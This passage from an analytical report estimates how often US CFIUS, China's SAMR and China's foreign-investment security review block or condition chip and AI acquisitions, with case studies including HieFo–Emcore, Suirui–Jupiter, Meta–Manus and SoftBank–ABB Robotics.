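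HieFo and Emcore closed their deal without filing with CFIUS. HieFo filed only after the CFIUS team that searches for unreported deals had investigated, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Statement on the President's Decision Ordering the Divestment of Interests*. CFIUS then identified the risks that HieFo's owner might gain access to Emcore's intellectual property and know-how, and that HieFo might divert the supply of indium phosphide chips away from the United States. Emcore, the seller, which had itself changed hands in February 2025, says in *A Brief Update Regarding Recent Headlines* that it cooperated with the review and that HieFo could not resolve the concerns about HieFo's ownership and control.

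On January 2, 2026, President Trump prohibited HieFo Corporation's purchase of assets from EMCORE Corporation, 20 months after the deal closed. The White House order, *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Assets of EMCORE Corporation by HieFo Corporation*, gave HieFo 180 days to sell everything it had bought, including the patents and know-how. In the meantime, HieFo could not let outsiders see the technology without permission. It had to certify every week that it was complying and name any proposed buyer to CFIUS, which then had 30 days to object.

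HieFo found a buyer that CFIUS accepted. Semtech, a California chip company, bought HieFo for about $34 million in cash, Semiconductor Today reported. That is more than 11 times what HieFo had paid Emcore, although the two prices are not strictly comparable, since Semtech bought the whole company after HieFo had run the business for at least 20 months. A forced seller can still get a good price when an American company wants the asset. The case counts as a stopped deal under both the strict rule and the broad rule, and it shows that a low price does not protect a small AI or chip deal from being stopped.

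### Suirui and Jupiter Systems

The Jupiter case took longer and went to court. Jupiter Systems makes hardware and software for video walls, the large panels that control rooms use to watch many data feeds at once, and its customers include the US military. Suirui, a Chinese company, bought Jupiter from the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn on February 28, 2020. The Congressional Research Service's *The Department of Justice's First Lawsuit Enforcing a Presidential Order* (2026) describes what followed.

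Suirui did not report the purchase. CFIUS asked for a notice in 2024, and the parties filed one. The committee found that a company on the US government's list of Chinese military companies held an indirect interest in Suirui and could appoint one of its directors. On July 8, 2025, more than five years after closing, President Trump ordered Suirui to sell within 120 days. CFIUS extended the deadline, but Suirui did not sell, and the Justice Department sued in February 2026. The department said this was the first suit to ask a federal district court to enforce such an order.

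Suirui said it was willing to sell on reasonable terms. Its main defense was that CFIUS had violated its right to due process by not showing it the unclassified evidence behind the decision. The Justice Department replied that the district court could not consider that argument, because the screening law requires challenges to go to a federal appeals court. On May 26, 2026, the judge disagreed with the department and considered the defense, but rejected it because CFIUS's letters to the companies had described its concerns and the unclassified evidence, and the companies had had a chance to answer. The judge put Jupiter under a court-appointed receiver while the case continues.

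Both sides accepted that courts cannot review the President's finding of a security risk, so a buyer can challenge the procedure but not the finding itself. Even a successful court challenge is therefore unlikely to rescue a prohibited deal. Forecasters should give that possibility much less weight than the chance that a president changes course, as happened with US Steel.

### Deals that nobody filed

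The HieFo and Suirui cases were unusual, because CFIUS pursues few of the deals it notices. In 2025 it identified thousands of purchases that the parties might have needed to file or that it might want to review. It examined 90 of them, opened official inquiries into 62 and requested a filing in nine. In two more cases the parties filed after CFIUS had contacted them but before it made a formal request. CFIUS therefore requested filings for about 10% of the deals it examined and well under 1% of those it identified.

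When CFIUS has to request a filing, the risk that the president will prohibit the deal is many times the 1.0 percent for notices overall. Bass, Berry & Sims counted the Jupiter order as only the fourth against a deal that the parties had not notified, and HieFo brings the total to five of 11 orders. Yet CFIUS very likely requests no more than a few dozen such filings a year, while it receives more than 200 notices of all kinds. The nine requests and two orders in 2025 imply a prohibition rate of about one in five, but that estimate is unreliable because CFIUS had requested Jupiter's notice in 2024 and the number of requests changes from year to year.

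Skipping a filing has also become riskier for chip and AI companies. Many purchases of companies with export-controlled technology require a filing, and 51 of the 140 declarations in 2025 were mandatory. CFIUS formally found two breaches of the filing requirement that year.

### Chinese buyers and chip companies

Chinese investors filed 92 of the 649 notices from 2023 to 2025, more than investors from any other country. Three of the four presidential decisions listed for those years concerned Chinese buyers (MineOne, Suirui and HieFo), equal to 3.3 percent of Chinese investors' notices. The fourth was a prohibition on Nippon Steel that the government never enforced. Investors from all other countries filed 557 notices, so their rate was 0.2 percent. Investors from the United Arab Emirates filed 61 notices, and no president has prohibited a purchase by any of them.

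Counting notices understates the gap, because Chinese buyers refile more often. Chinese investors filed the most notices in 2025, with 33, but Japan, the United Arab Emirates and Canada lead when CFIUS counts each deal once. Canadian investors filed only 15 notices. If the ranking covers notices alone, as its wording suggests, Chinese investors rank below Canadian ones and so had at most 15 separate deals under review. The two orders from that year amount to at least 13 percent of those deals. Both orders concerned purchases that the buyers had not filed with CFIUS before closing, so the rate for a Chinese buyer who files early would be lower.

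CFIUS does not say which countries or industries the seven abandoned deals came from. Assuming first that none of the seven came from a given country or industry, and then that all of them did, still gives lower and upper limits for that group.

| Group, 2025 | Notices | Fewest stopped | Most stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese buyers | 33 | 2 | 9 | 6% to 27% |
| Makers of chips and electronic components | 17 | 1 | 8 | 6% to 47% |

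These limits assume that CFIUS lists HieFo under both China and chips, which seems likely. The range for chip makers is too wide to be very useful, and refiling would widen it further.

Chip and component makers were the targets in 37 notices from 2023 to 2025, or 5.8 percent of the notices that did not involve real estate. If their share was the same over the whole decade, they account for about 130 notices since 2016. Three of the nine orders in that period concerned chip makers, not counting Aixtron, which makes machinery and so probably belongs to another category. Three orders in about 130 notices is a rate of 2.3 percent, about six times the rate for all notices. The true multiple may be smaller, because Chinese funds were buying many more chip companies in 2016 and 2017 than they are now, so the chip share of notices was probably higher then.

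The buyer's nationality explains part of that excess. Chinese investors filed 20 notices for manufacturers of any kind from 2023 to 2025, so they filed at most 20 of the 37 chip notices. At least 17 came from other buyers, and no president prohibited any of those deals. Japanese or Dutch buyers of American chip designers have therefore fared much better than the four semiconductor orders might suggest, although some may have abandoned deals under pressure.

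The tables show even less about AI, because CFIUS sorts targets by standard industry codes and no code exists for companies that develop AI models. Such a company could fall under software publishing, computer systems design or scientific research services, which also cover ordinary business software and drug research. Together these categories account for 163 notices in three years. None of the 11 prohibited deals involved an AI developer as the target.

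## China: merger control by SAMR

SAMR concluded 706 merger reviews in 2025. According to Chambers, it cleared 687 deals without conditions, cleared five with conditions and prohibited one, and the parties withdrew the other 13 after SAMR had accepted their filings. SAMR formally intervened, by prohibiting a deal or attaching conditions, in six reviews, or 0.85 percent. Including the withdrawals brings the total to 19, or 2.7 percent.

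For 2026 SAMR has published totals up to the end of September, which 孔 (2026), in *国家市场监督管理总局：前三季度完成经营者集中反垄断审查440件*, sets out in detail.

| | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews concluded | 706 | 440 |
| Cleared without conditions | 687 | 420 |
| Cleared with conditions | 5 | 2 |
| Prohibited | 1 | 1 |
| Withdrawn after acceptance | 13 | 17 |
| Formal intervention | 0.85% | 0.7% |
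| Formal intervention plus withdrawals | 2.7% | 4.5% |

Withdrawals have risen from 1.8 to 3.9 percent of reviews. SAMR does not say how many were made for commercial reasons, so rates that count withdrawals are upper limits on the share of accepted filings that SAMR stopped or conditioned.

Neither rate is much use for a chip deal, because most filings are for very different deals. Of the 420 deals that SAMR cleared without conditions in the first nine months of 2026, 373 went through the simplified procedure for easy cases. In 224 of the 420, all the companies were Chinese. One was a coal logistics venture in Xinjiang, which SAMR cleared in January, two weeks after accepting the filing.

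SAMR's intervention rate is considerably higher when simplified cases are excluded. Under the normal procedure, it cleared 47 deals without conditions, attached conditions to two and prohibited one, so it intervened in three of 50 decisions, or 6 percent. A merger of two large chip companies with overlapping products would usually be reviewed under this procedure.

### Adverse decisions since 2008

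China's merger law took effect in August 2008. SAMR and its predecessor in this role, the Ministry of Commerce, have published every prohibition and conditional approval, which lawyers together call "adverse decisions". The last column of this table counts deals involving chips, chipmaking materials and machines, or chip design software.

| Period | Conditional approvals | Prohibitions | Chip deals among them |
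|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 2013–2017 | 19 | 1 | 3 |
| 2018–2022 | 22 | 1 | 6 |
| 2023 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026, to October | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 70 | 5 | 11 |

The number of decisions fell to one in 2024 and rose to six in 2025. Emch (2025) attributes the quiet period to Covid, when China's leaders told officials to be pragmatic and friendly to business. That may be right, but the numbers are small enough that the changes could be chance. The average up to 2025 was about four decisions a year. At a constant rate of four, about one year in 11 would have no more than one decision, and about one in five would have six or more.

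All four decisions of 2026 concerned other industries. *市场监管总局：上半年累计审结经营者集中案件298起* (第一财经, 2026) reports that SAMR attached conditions to American Axle's purchase of the British car-parts maker Dowlais. SAMR also attached conditions to Tencent's purchase of the audio platform Ximalaya and prohibited a bottled-gas venture in Foshan. In October it attached six conditions to a merger of two lift-advertising companies.

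The 11 chip decisions were:

- MediaTek and MStar (2013)
- NXP and Freescale (2015)
- ASE and SPIL (2017)
- KLA and Orbotech (2019)
- Infineon and Cypress (2020)
- Nvidia and Mellanox (2020)
- SK hynix and Intel's flash-memory business (2021)
- GlobalWafers and Siltronic (2022)
- AMD and Xilinx (2022)
- MaxLinear and Silicon Motion (2023)
- Synopsys and Ansys (2025)

Including data storage, data-center networks and server software adds seven more decisions, including those on Broadcom's purchase of VMware in 2023 and Keysight's purchase of Spirent in 2025. Computing then accounts for 18 of the 75 adverse decisions, or 24 percent.

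SAMR approved all 18 deals with conditions. It has never formally prohibited a chip merger. The five prohibitions concerned fruit juice, container shipping, video-game streaming, a drug ingredient and bottled gas. The greater danger for a chip deal is that the contract expires before SAMR decides, as happened with Qualcomm's bid for NXP in 2018.

### A rate for chip deals between foreign companies

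SAMR does not publish the number of chip mergers it reviews, so any rate has to use an estimate of that number. All 11 chip decisions concerned companies from outside mainland China, so the right comparison is with deals that involve only foreign companies. The estimate below covers 2021 to 2025. *China has concluded a total of 3667 cases of operators' concentration* (GMT8 Press, 2026) gives the total number of reviews for those years.

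| Step | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All reviews, 2021–2025 | 3,667 | SAMR's total |
| Reviews in electronics manufacturing | At most about 220 | No more than 25 of 420 clean approvals in 2026 |
| Those between foreign companies only | About 72 | 33 percent of clean approvals in 2026 |
| Chip deals approved with conditions | 5 | The list above |
| Estimated rate | 7% | 5 out of 72 |

The figure of 25 is an inference from SAMR's summary, which lists 25 deals for chemicals and then names electronics, without a number, among the other busy industries. Electronics also includes phones and computers, so the true number of chip deals could be well below 72, which would raise the rate. If only half of the 72 concerned chips, the rate would be 14 percent. The number could also be higher, because the chip industry is more international than most and SAMR may classify some chip designers as software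 companies. If all 220 electronics deals were between foreign chip companies, the rate would be about 2 percent.

Even if 72 is the right total, five cases are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from 2 to 15 percent. The rate is probably above 7 percent for two large chip companies that compete with each other, because the 72 include small purchases and joint ventures. But the American radio-chip makers Skyworks and Qorvo completed their merger in October 2026, according to Semiconductor Today's *Skyworks completes combination with Qorvo*, and SAMR has announced no conditions on it. The chip-equipment makers Axcelis and Veeco were still waiting for SAMR's approval in November, according to Evertiq's *Axcelis and Veeco push merger closing to Q1 2027* (2026).

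### What SAMR demands

Chip companies that get conditional approval usually have to make promises about how they will treat Chinese customers, and sometimes also have to sell part of the business.

Synopsys makes software that engineers use to design chips. Ansys makes software that simulates how a product will behave physically, for instance how much power a chip will use. According to Emch, SAMR objected to their merger because the companies competed directly in several kinds of design software, and because the merged company could exploit its strength in other kinds by making them work badly with rivals' products. SAMR approved the deal on July 14, 2025.

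Keysight and Spirent both make equipment for testing computer networks. SAMR approved Keysight's purchase of Spirent on September 28, 2025, after Keysight agreed to sell the parts of Spirent that overlapped most with its own business. Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China* (2026) lists the conditions in both cases. EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* is the source for the conditions on Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a maker of fast connections between computers.

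| Demand | Synopsys–Ansys | Keysight–Spirent | Nvidia–Mellanox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of a unit | Synopsys's optical and photonic simulation software; Ansys's power-analysis software | Spirent's high-speed Ethernet and network-security testing businesses | None published |
| Continued supply to Chinese customers | Yes, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms | None published | Yes |
| No bundling | Yes | None published | Yes |
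| Interoperability | Yes, at the request of Chinese customers or other software suppliers | None published | Yes |
| Other | One confidential condition | One confidential condition | Open-source software, protection of information, and two confidential conditions |

A ban on bundling prevents the merged company from making customers buy one product to get another. An interoperability condition requires it to keep its products working with those of competitors, so a Chinese chip designer that uses Ansys's simulator with another firm's layout software can continue to do so. Synopsys must meet these conditions for ten years.

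Slaughter and May's *A Look Back at the Year of the Snake* (2026) warns that such promises can limit a company's pricing, contracts and product plans for up to a decade. They belong at level 3 on the severity scale used earlier, because the buyer loses the final say on some business decisions. The burden may also be heavier than the published conditions show, since six of the seven decisions that Wolters Kluwer's *The 2025 Comeback of Chinese Merger Control Enforcement* examines include at least one condition that SAMR kept secret.

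SAMR may impose conditions on a deal that no other authority objects to. Fangda Partners' *Playing offence* (2023) reports that the European, Korean and British competition authorities and CFIUS all cleared the Korean memory maker SK hynix's purchase of Intel's flash-memory business. SAMR decided last and imposed conditions on the companies' conduct.

### Supply promises and US export controls

A company that promises SAMR it will keep supplying Chinese customers may later be unable to do so without breaking American law. US export controls can require a license for advanced chips, chip-making machines and design software, and the US government can refuse it.

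Nvidia probably ran into this problem. Two years after it accepted SAMR's conditions on Mellanox, the United States began restricting sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. In December 2024 SAMR opened an investigation into whether Nvidia had kept its promises, and in September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the merger law. SAMR has not said publicly which promise it thinks Nvidia broke, so the link to export controls is likely but unproven.

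Synopsys nearly faced the same conflict before its merger closed. The US government restricted sales of chip design software to China in late May 2025 and lifted the restriction in early July. Less than two weeks later, SAMR approved the merger on condition that Synopsys keep supplying that software. If the restriction had remained, Synopsys could not have made that commitment in full.

Export controls therefore leave less room for a settlement. A company can offer to supply whatever the law allows, but that would exclude the products Chinese customers most want. If SAMR rejects the offer, the remaining outcomes are a sale of assets, a long pause or a prohibition.

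### Would an AI company with few sales in China have to file?

An acquisition usually does not have to be notified to SAMR if the company being bought has less than 800 million yuan in Chinese sales, because at least two of the companies involved must each pass that threshold. Sales outside China do not count toward it.

Suppose an American cloud company with 20 billion yuan of Chinese sales buys an American AI developer. The developer has $10 billion of revenue worldwide, of which only $20 million, or about 143 million yuan, comes from China. Together, the companies pass the worldwide threshold of 12 billion yuan. But only the buyer has more than 800 million yuan of Chinese sales, so they have no duty to file. The same holds if two AI developers merge and neither has significant Chinese sales.

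Buying only part of a developer can change whether the deal must be filed. The law counts the sales of every company in a controlling shareholder's group, and according to Chambers it excludes the seller's other businesses only if the seller gives up control. If two cloud companies with large Chinese sales end up jointly controlling the developer, both pass the 800 million yuan threshold and must file, even if the developer earns nothing in China. A minority investor may also count as having control if it can appoint directors or veto major decisions. AI developers that raise money from several large technology companies should therefore look at the investors' Chinese sales as well as their own. Such a filing would often qualify for the simplified procedure if the developer does no business in China.

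SAMR can call in a deal below the thresholds only if it has evidence that the deal harms or may harm competition, and this power has no time limit. If the deal has already closed, the parties have 120 days to file after SAMR writes to them. Call-in reviews usually take six months to a year, according to JD Supra's *Managing Merger Control Call-in Risk in China*.

In May 2024, SAMR requested a filing for Synopsys–Ansys even though, according to Fangda Partners (2025), Ansys's sales in China fell short of the threshold. It was the first call-in to end in a conditional approval. SAMR also called in the Chinese drug maker Wuhan Yongtong's purchase of Shandong Huatai almost six years after closing, and in July 2025 ordered the buyer to undo it. Keysight and Spirent filed below the thresholds without a formal request, although Emch suspects that SAMR may have asked them orally. Three of the six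 adverse decisions in 2025 therefore concerned deals that the parties had no automatic duty to file.

Chambers counts only two formal call-ins since SAMR gained the power in 2022. Slaughter and May uses a looser definition and lists five cases, three of them involving chips, chip software or network equipment. SAMR began investigating one of the five, Qualcomm's purchase of the chip company Autotalks, in October 2025.

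For an AI developer with no Chinese customers, the risk depends mainly on the buyer. SAMR would have to show some effect on competition in China, which is hard if neither company sells there. It could make that case more easily against a buyer that sells chips or cloud services in China. Such a buyer would also have Chinese business to lose if it ignored the request. Under SAMR's guidelines for internet platforms, officials should also watch small deals involving start-ups, or companies whose market share looks low because their product is free or cheap. That description would fit many AI companies. China's separate security review, which stopped Meta's purchase of Manus, does not depend on these sales thresholds.

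### Competition policy or trade leverage

People who follow SAMR disagree about why it intervenes in foreign deals. It may be protecting competition, as other merger authorities do, or the Chinese government may be using merger reviews to secure supplies and gain bargaining power against the United States.

Several facts suggest that competition policy explains SAMR's adverse decisions. In about 90 percent of those decisions since 2008, the parties held more than 35 percent of some market, according to Wolters Kluwer, and under SAMR's guidelines harm is likely above that level. The sales that SAMR forced in 2025 also matched American requirements. The US Federal Trade Commission had already required Synopsys and Ansys to sell the same kinds of software, and the Justice Department had required Keysight to sell the same Spirent businesses. SAMR also acts against Chinese companies. Three of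 its four adverse decisions in 2026 concerned deals between Chinese firms, including Tencent, one of the country's largest technology companies.

Around 80 percent of adverse decisions since 2008 involved only foreign companies, while foreign-only deals made up a third of unconditional approvals in 2026. If that share had been the same for the whole period, a foreign-only deal would have been about eight times as likely as any other to receive an adverse decision. The true figure is probably smaller, because Chinese companies filed fewer deals in the early years. Market power also explains some of the gap, because foreign companies carry out many of the largest global mergers.

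SAMR's own statements are stronger evidence that it looks beyond competition. It has presented its conditions on a Chilean lithium venture as securing raw materials for Chinese companies, according to MLex's *China's SAMR uses lithium merger to highlight support for private-sector growth* (2026). When the grain traders Bunge and Viterra merged, SAMR required supply commitments although their combined market shares were only 20 to 40 percent. It defined those markets to include only imported grain. Huld links both sets of conditions to China's reliance on imports, which makes them a matter of national security as well as price.

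Using a merger as a bargaining chip in a trade dispute is different from securing supplies, and the evidence for it is mostly about timing and targets. Google, Nvidia, Qualcomm and DuPont all faced Chinese competition investigations that became public or moved forward during the year to February 2026, and Slaughter and May note that each case involved a major American group. SAMR publicly paused the DuPont investigation without giving a reason. The approval of Synopsys–Ansys so soon after the United States lifted its software restriction looks like part of a bargain, but the review had already lasted a year and may have been ready to end.

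Competition seems to explain fairly well which deals SAMR singles out, and industrial policy explains the commitments to Chinese customers that it requires. Trade leverage is a plausible explanation for the timing of its decisions on some American deals. A forecaster should therefore look first at the companies' combined share of the relevant Chinese market. US-China relations affect the closing date more than they affect whether SAMR will want conditions.

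## China: security review of foreign investment

China is publicly known to have prohibited two deals under its security review of foreign investment, both in 2026. One decision undid Meta's purchase of the AI company Manus. The other barred SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, from buying the Chinese part of ABB's robotics division. Neither target had its headquarters in China, as Manus was based in Singapore and ABB is Swiss.

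### How the review reaches companies registered abroad

China's Foreign Investment Law, in force since January 2020, provides for a review of foreign investment that may affect national security. The government's measures on security review, which took effect on January 18, 2021, put the NDRC and the Ministry of Commerce jointly in charge of the review office.

The measures cover investments that foreigners make in China "directly or indirectly", so they can apply to the purchase of a company registered abroad. Many Chinese start-ups have a parent company in the Cayman Islands or Singapore, which makes it easier to raise foreign money, and a subsidiary in China that employs the engineers. A foreign company that buys the parent gains control of the subsidiary, even though the subsidiary's shares don't change hands. The same reasoning applies when one multinational buys another that owns a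 factory in China.

The definition of control is broad. A buyer has control if it holds at least half of the shares, or if it holds a smaller stake but its votes can significantly influence the company's decisions. It also has control if it can otherwise significantly influence personnel, finances or technology. A minority investor with a veto could therefore have to file.

The parties must file before they invest and wait for the decision. If they don't file, the office can order them to. It can approve an investment, approve it with conditions or prohibit it. If the parties have already made a prohibited investment, they must sell the shares or assets by a deadline and restore the situation that existed before it.

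A foreign company with no subsidiary, staff or assets in China seems to fall outside these rules. It is less clear how far a company can cut its ties to China and still be covered, and the Manus case depended on that question.

### Meta and Manus

Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The start-up that makes it, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025 and rebranded as a Singapore company that summer, laying off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026).

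Meta completed its purchase of Manus in late December 2025. The price was about $2 billion, four times what investors had thought the company was worth in April, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). On January 8, 2026, a commerce ministry spokesperson, He Yadong, said that the ministry and other departments would assess whether the deal complied with China's laws on export controls, technology transfer and outbound investment, which govern what leaves the country. He did not list the security review, which governs foreign investment coming in.

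In March, according to press reports, the authorities barred Manus's founders from leaving China. On April 27 the security review office prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to undo it, about four months after closing. The US government took 20 months to order HieFo to sell and more than five years to order Suirui to do the same.

The office's notice referred to a foreign purchase of the "Manus project" without identifying the buyer or giving a reason, according to EconoTimes' *China Blocks SoftBank’s Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026). The word "project" does not identify a legal entity, so it is unclear whether the office based its decision on a remaining Chinese subsidiary, on technology that engineers had developed in China, or on the move to Singapore itself. It is also unclear whether the office would have accepted another buyer or a smaller stake.

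Two Chinese lawyers have offered theories about the case, but the source is an AI-generated summary on Caixin's page, so they deserve some caution. Jason Jia of Zhong Lun Law Firm pointed to Manus's move to Singapore and the transfer of data across the border. Zhan Kai of Yuanda Partners thought that Manus's methods for planning tasks and calling on other software might be on China's list of restricted technology exports, even though the company had no foundation model (a large general-purpose model) of its own. Both theories fit the January statement on export controls better than a review of foreign investment. They suggest that the government chose the security review because it gave the power to cancel a completed deal, not because foreign ownership was the main worry.

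Meta had said the deal "complied fully with applicable law", but it carried out the order. From early June it barred Manus and its staff from its internal data systems, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026) reported that Meta had also told its own staff to phase out Manus, and that Manus's founders were seeking $1 billion to buy the company back, half of the reported sale price.

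On August 11 Manus told its users that it was becoming independent again. It would delete the data that "certain users" had generated since Meta acquired it on December 29, and gave them until August 23 to make copies. It said the deletion was "to comply with regulatory requirements in specific parts of the world", according to *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026). TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports that by early September Manus was operating independently under its original founders.

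The separation returned the company to its founders, but Meta's engineers kept whatever they had learned in the five months before the data systems were disconnected. An AI company's value lies largely in know-how, so this limits what any government can achieve by undoing a completed purchase.

Chinese officials cannot enforce an order in California or Singapore, but China probably had enough leverage to make Meta comply. Its authorities could keep the target's founders in the country, and Meta earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers. A buyer with no Chinese revenue would be harder to pressure if the target's founders had all left China.

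Manus counts as a block under both the strict and the broad rule, in the form of a forced sale.

### SoftBank and ABB Robotics

On October 8, 2025, SoftBank agreed to buy the robotics division of ABB, a Swiss maker of electrical and automation equipment, for $5.375 billion. SoftBank Group's *Acquisition of ABB Ltd’s Robotics Business* (2025) lists the European Union, China and the United States among the places where the deal needed approval, and gives mid-to-late 2026 as the expected closing date.

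The European Commission cleared SoftBank's purchase of ABB's robotics business without conditions in March 2026, while the US review was still open in November, according to *中国否决软银54亿美元收购ABB机器人业务* (2026), an article from the Chinese service of the Russian state news agency Sputnik. On August 6, SoftBank still expected to close the deal within its fiscal year, which ends in March 2027, according to 东方财富网's *软银：正等待ABB机器人业务交易的审批* (2026).

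SoftBank received the Chinese office's notice on November 4. SoftBank said that the office had barred the acquisition in China, and ABB said the same the next day. But the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Chinese authorities would block the full sale, according to EconoTimes' *China Bars SoftBank's Acquisition of ABB Robotics Business in China* (2026).

The companies' statements are better evidence of what the notice prohibits, because SoftBank received it and both companies have to be accurate with their shareholders. According to those statements, the ban covers only the Chinese business. But the newspaper may still be right about the ban's effect, because SoftBank agreed to buy all the shares of one new holding company for the whole division and cannot complete that purchase as planned while it is barred from owning the Chinese part. Europa Press'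 *China bloquea la compra por 4.782 millones de la división de robótica* (2026) likewise described the ban on the Chinese business as an obstacle to buying the whole division.

Leaving out the Chinese business would be costly. China is the division's largest market, and the division makes more than 90 percent of the robots it sells there locally, including at a $150 million factory in Shanghai, according to Inside IT's *China blockiert ABB-Deal mit Softbank* (2026). If ABB kept the Chinese business or sold it to someone else, the two owners would have to agree on who may use the designs and software, and SoftBank would presumably want a lower price.

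ABB gave no reason for the prohibition. According to the Financial Times, officials feared that data from robot production could go abroad and help train AI models, possibly including those of OpenAI, in which SoftBank holds a large stake. They had also examined whether intellectual property had to stay in China and considered splitting off parts of the business to Chinese owners. This account is second-hand, but SoftBank's ties to an AI developer would explain why a government that had let a Swiss company own the business for years objected to a Japanese one.

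After the ban, both companies said they were still in talks, and SoftBank was exploring whether regulators would consider a revised deal. By November 9 neither had announced its next steps. ABB has a strong reason to rescue the sale. It had recently announced the purchase of the British firm Rotork for $5.5 billion, and its chief executive had pointed to the expected proceeds from the robotics sale at the time.

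The case counts as a partial block, and the purchase as a whole is still pending.

### Estimating a rate without a denominator

Without a published count of reviews, a forecaster can instead calculate the share of foreign purchases of Chinese-linked AI and robotics companies that were prohibited, whether or not the parties filed for review. This rate is arguably more useful, because outsiders usually learn of a deal when the companies announce it and do not know whether they will file.

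Company announcements and press reports since 2021 describe at least the following eight deals. A target is "Chinese-linked" if its main business, origins or a large part of its operations were in China.

| Year | Buyer | Target | What the buyer sought | Known prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | General Motors | Momenta (self-driving software) | Minority stake | None |
| 2022 | SoftBank's Vision Fund 2, Temasek and others | JAKA (robot arms) | Minority stakes | None |
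| 2022 | Volkswagen | Joint venture with Horizon Robotics (self-driving technology) | 60 percent | None |
| 2024 | Prosperity7 (a Saudi Aramco fund) | Zhipu (AI models) | Minority stake | None |
| 2025 | Benchmark (a US venture fund) | Manus | Minority stake | None |
| 2025 | Meta | Manus | The whole company | Yes |
| 2025 | SoftBank | ABB Robotics | The whole division | Yes, for the Chinese business |
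| 2026 | Grab (a Singapore ride-hailing firm) | Infermove (delivery robots) | The whole company | None |

The list is certainly incomplete, and the prohibition rate depends mostly on how many deals it includes. The last column below shows the range of true rates consistent with two prohibitions among that many deals.

| Deals counted | Number | Share prohibited | Consistent range |
|---|---|---|---|
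| Purchases of control worth over $1 billion | 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| All purchases of control on the list | 4 | 50% | 7% to 93% |
| The whole list | 8 | 25% | 3% to 65% |
| If the true list has 20 deals | 20 | 10% | 1% to 32% |
| If the true list has 100 deals | 100 | 2% | 0.2% to 7% |

SAMR's figures give a rough idea of how long the full list could be. From 2021 to 2025 it concluded at most about 220 reviews in electronics manufacturing, and about 47 percent of the deals it cleared without conditions in 2026 involved at least one foreign company. If the same share applied to the electronics reviews, up to about 100 of them involved a foreign company. Most of those deals had nothing to do with AI or robots, so 100 is probably too high. But the figure excludes software companies and deals below SAMR's thresholds, and the Manus deal was almost certainly below them.

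Adding the minority stakes lowers the rate from 50 to 25 percent, but they are poor comparisons for a takeover because the security review mostly covers purchases of control, and many of these investors probably did not have to file. For example, Benchmark's investment in Manus closed eight months before Meta's purchase, and the government questions about it came from the United States, which limits American investment in Chinese AI.

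Press coverage also distorts the list, because reporters cover nearly every billion-dollar deal whether it succeeds or fails, but cover a small purchase mainly when a government stops it. The list therefore exaggerates the risk for small deals much more than for large ones. For purchases of control worth over $1 billion, the three cases may be close to a complete record.

A reasonable estimate of the chance of prohibition might be one in three for a purchase of that size when the target's technology or operations are substantially Chinese, and a few percent for a small one. These are judgments, not measured rates. The first is well below the two in three observed because three cases are very few and one of the two prohibitions covered only part of the business. The second is based on the assumption that the full list of small deals is long and that hardly any were stopped.

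The number of prohibitions is uncertain too. The office does not have to announce a refusal, and the parties may withdraw before it issues one. In 2019 the supermarket chain Yonghui, which had a large foreign shareholder, dropped a bid for its rival Zhongbai during a security review under older rules. The public learned of it because the companies were listed on the stock exchange. A private start-up whose buyer withdrew might never disclose it, and any such cases would make the true rate of stopped deals higher than the publicly known rate.

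### Proposed limits on technology exports

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed changes to a related control on technology exports, the catalogue of technologies whose export the government bans or restricts. The draft covers 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, and the public had until November 15 to comment. The commerce ministry described the change as routine and not aimed at any particular country or company, EconoTimes reported.

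A foreign investor could still buy shares in a Chinese AI company under these rules, but the company needs a license to transfer a restricted technology abroad, even to its own foreign parent. A buyer that wants to use an AI developer's methods in its own country could therefore clear the security review and still fail to get them. The catalogue also affects start-ups long before any sale. If moving code to a Singapore parent counts as an export, a company that relocates as Manus did would need a license first, and the government could refuse it instead of having to undo an acquisition later.

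### A lasting change or two exceptions

The timing suggests that something changed. The measures had been in force for more than five years before the first known prohibition, and the second followed 191 days later. If two prohibitions fell at random between January 2021 and early December 2026, the chance that both would fall in 2026 is about 2.5 percent. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the period was picked after the fact. The chance that two random dates in those years would fall within 191 days of each other is about 17 percent, which is weak evidence on its own.

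The similarity of the cases is more persuasive. In both, a foreign company with large AI interests was buying a business with technology or data from China, and the reported worry was that these would leave the country. The draft export catalogue is consistent with that worry. The office has also shown that it will undo a completed deal and will stop one foreign owner from selling to another, so it is hard to see which kinds of purchase would now be out of its reach if the target still has substantial ties to China.

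The two cases may have been unusual, however. Manus had moved its headquarters out of China only months before the sale, which officials could easily have seen as an attempt to escape Chinese rules. A company that stayed in China and filed beforehand might fare better. SoftBank has a large stake in OpenAI, which few other buyers of a robot maker would have. It still expected approval the week before the ban. China's relations with Japan had also soured in November 2025 over remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister, although no source ties the decision to that dispute. Grab announced its purchase of Infermove in January 2026, the month the commerce ministry began looking at Manus, without any known objection.

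China has said that it remains open to foreign investment in technology. That statement is weak evidence on its own, but the minority stakes and the Infermove purchase are consistent with it. The change is probably lasting but narrow. Foreign companies that develop advanced AI, or own much of a company that does, now face a serious risk of prohibition when they try to buy control of a business with Chinese technology or data. There is much less evidence of a new risk for other buyers.

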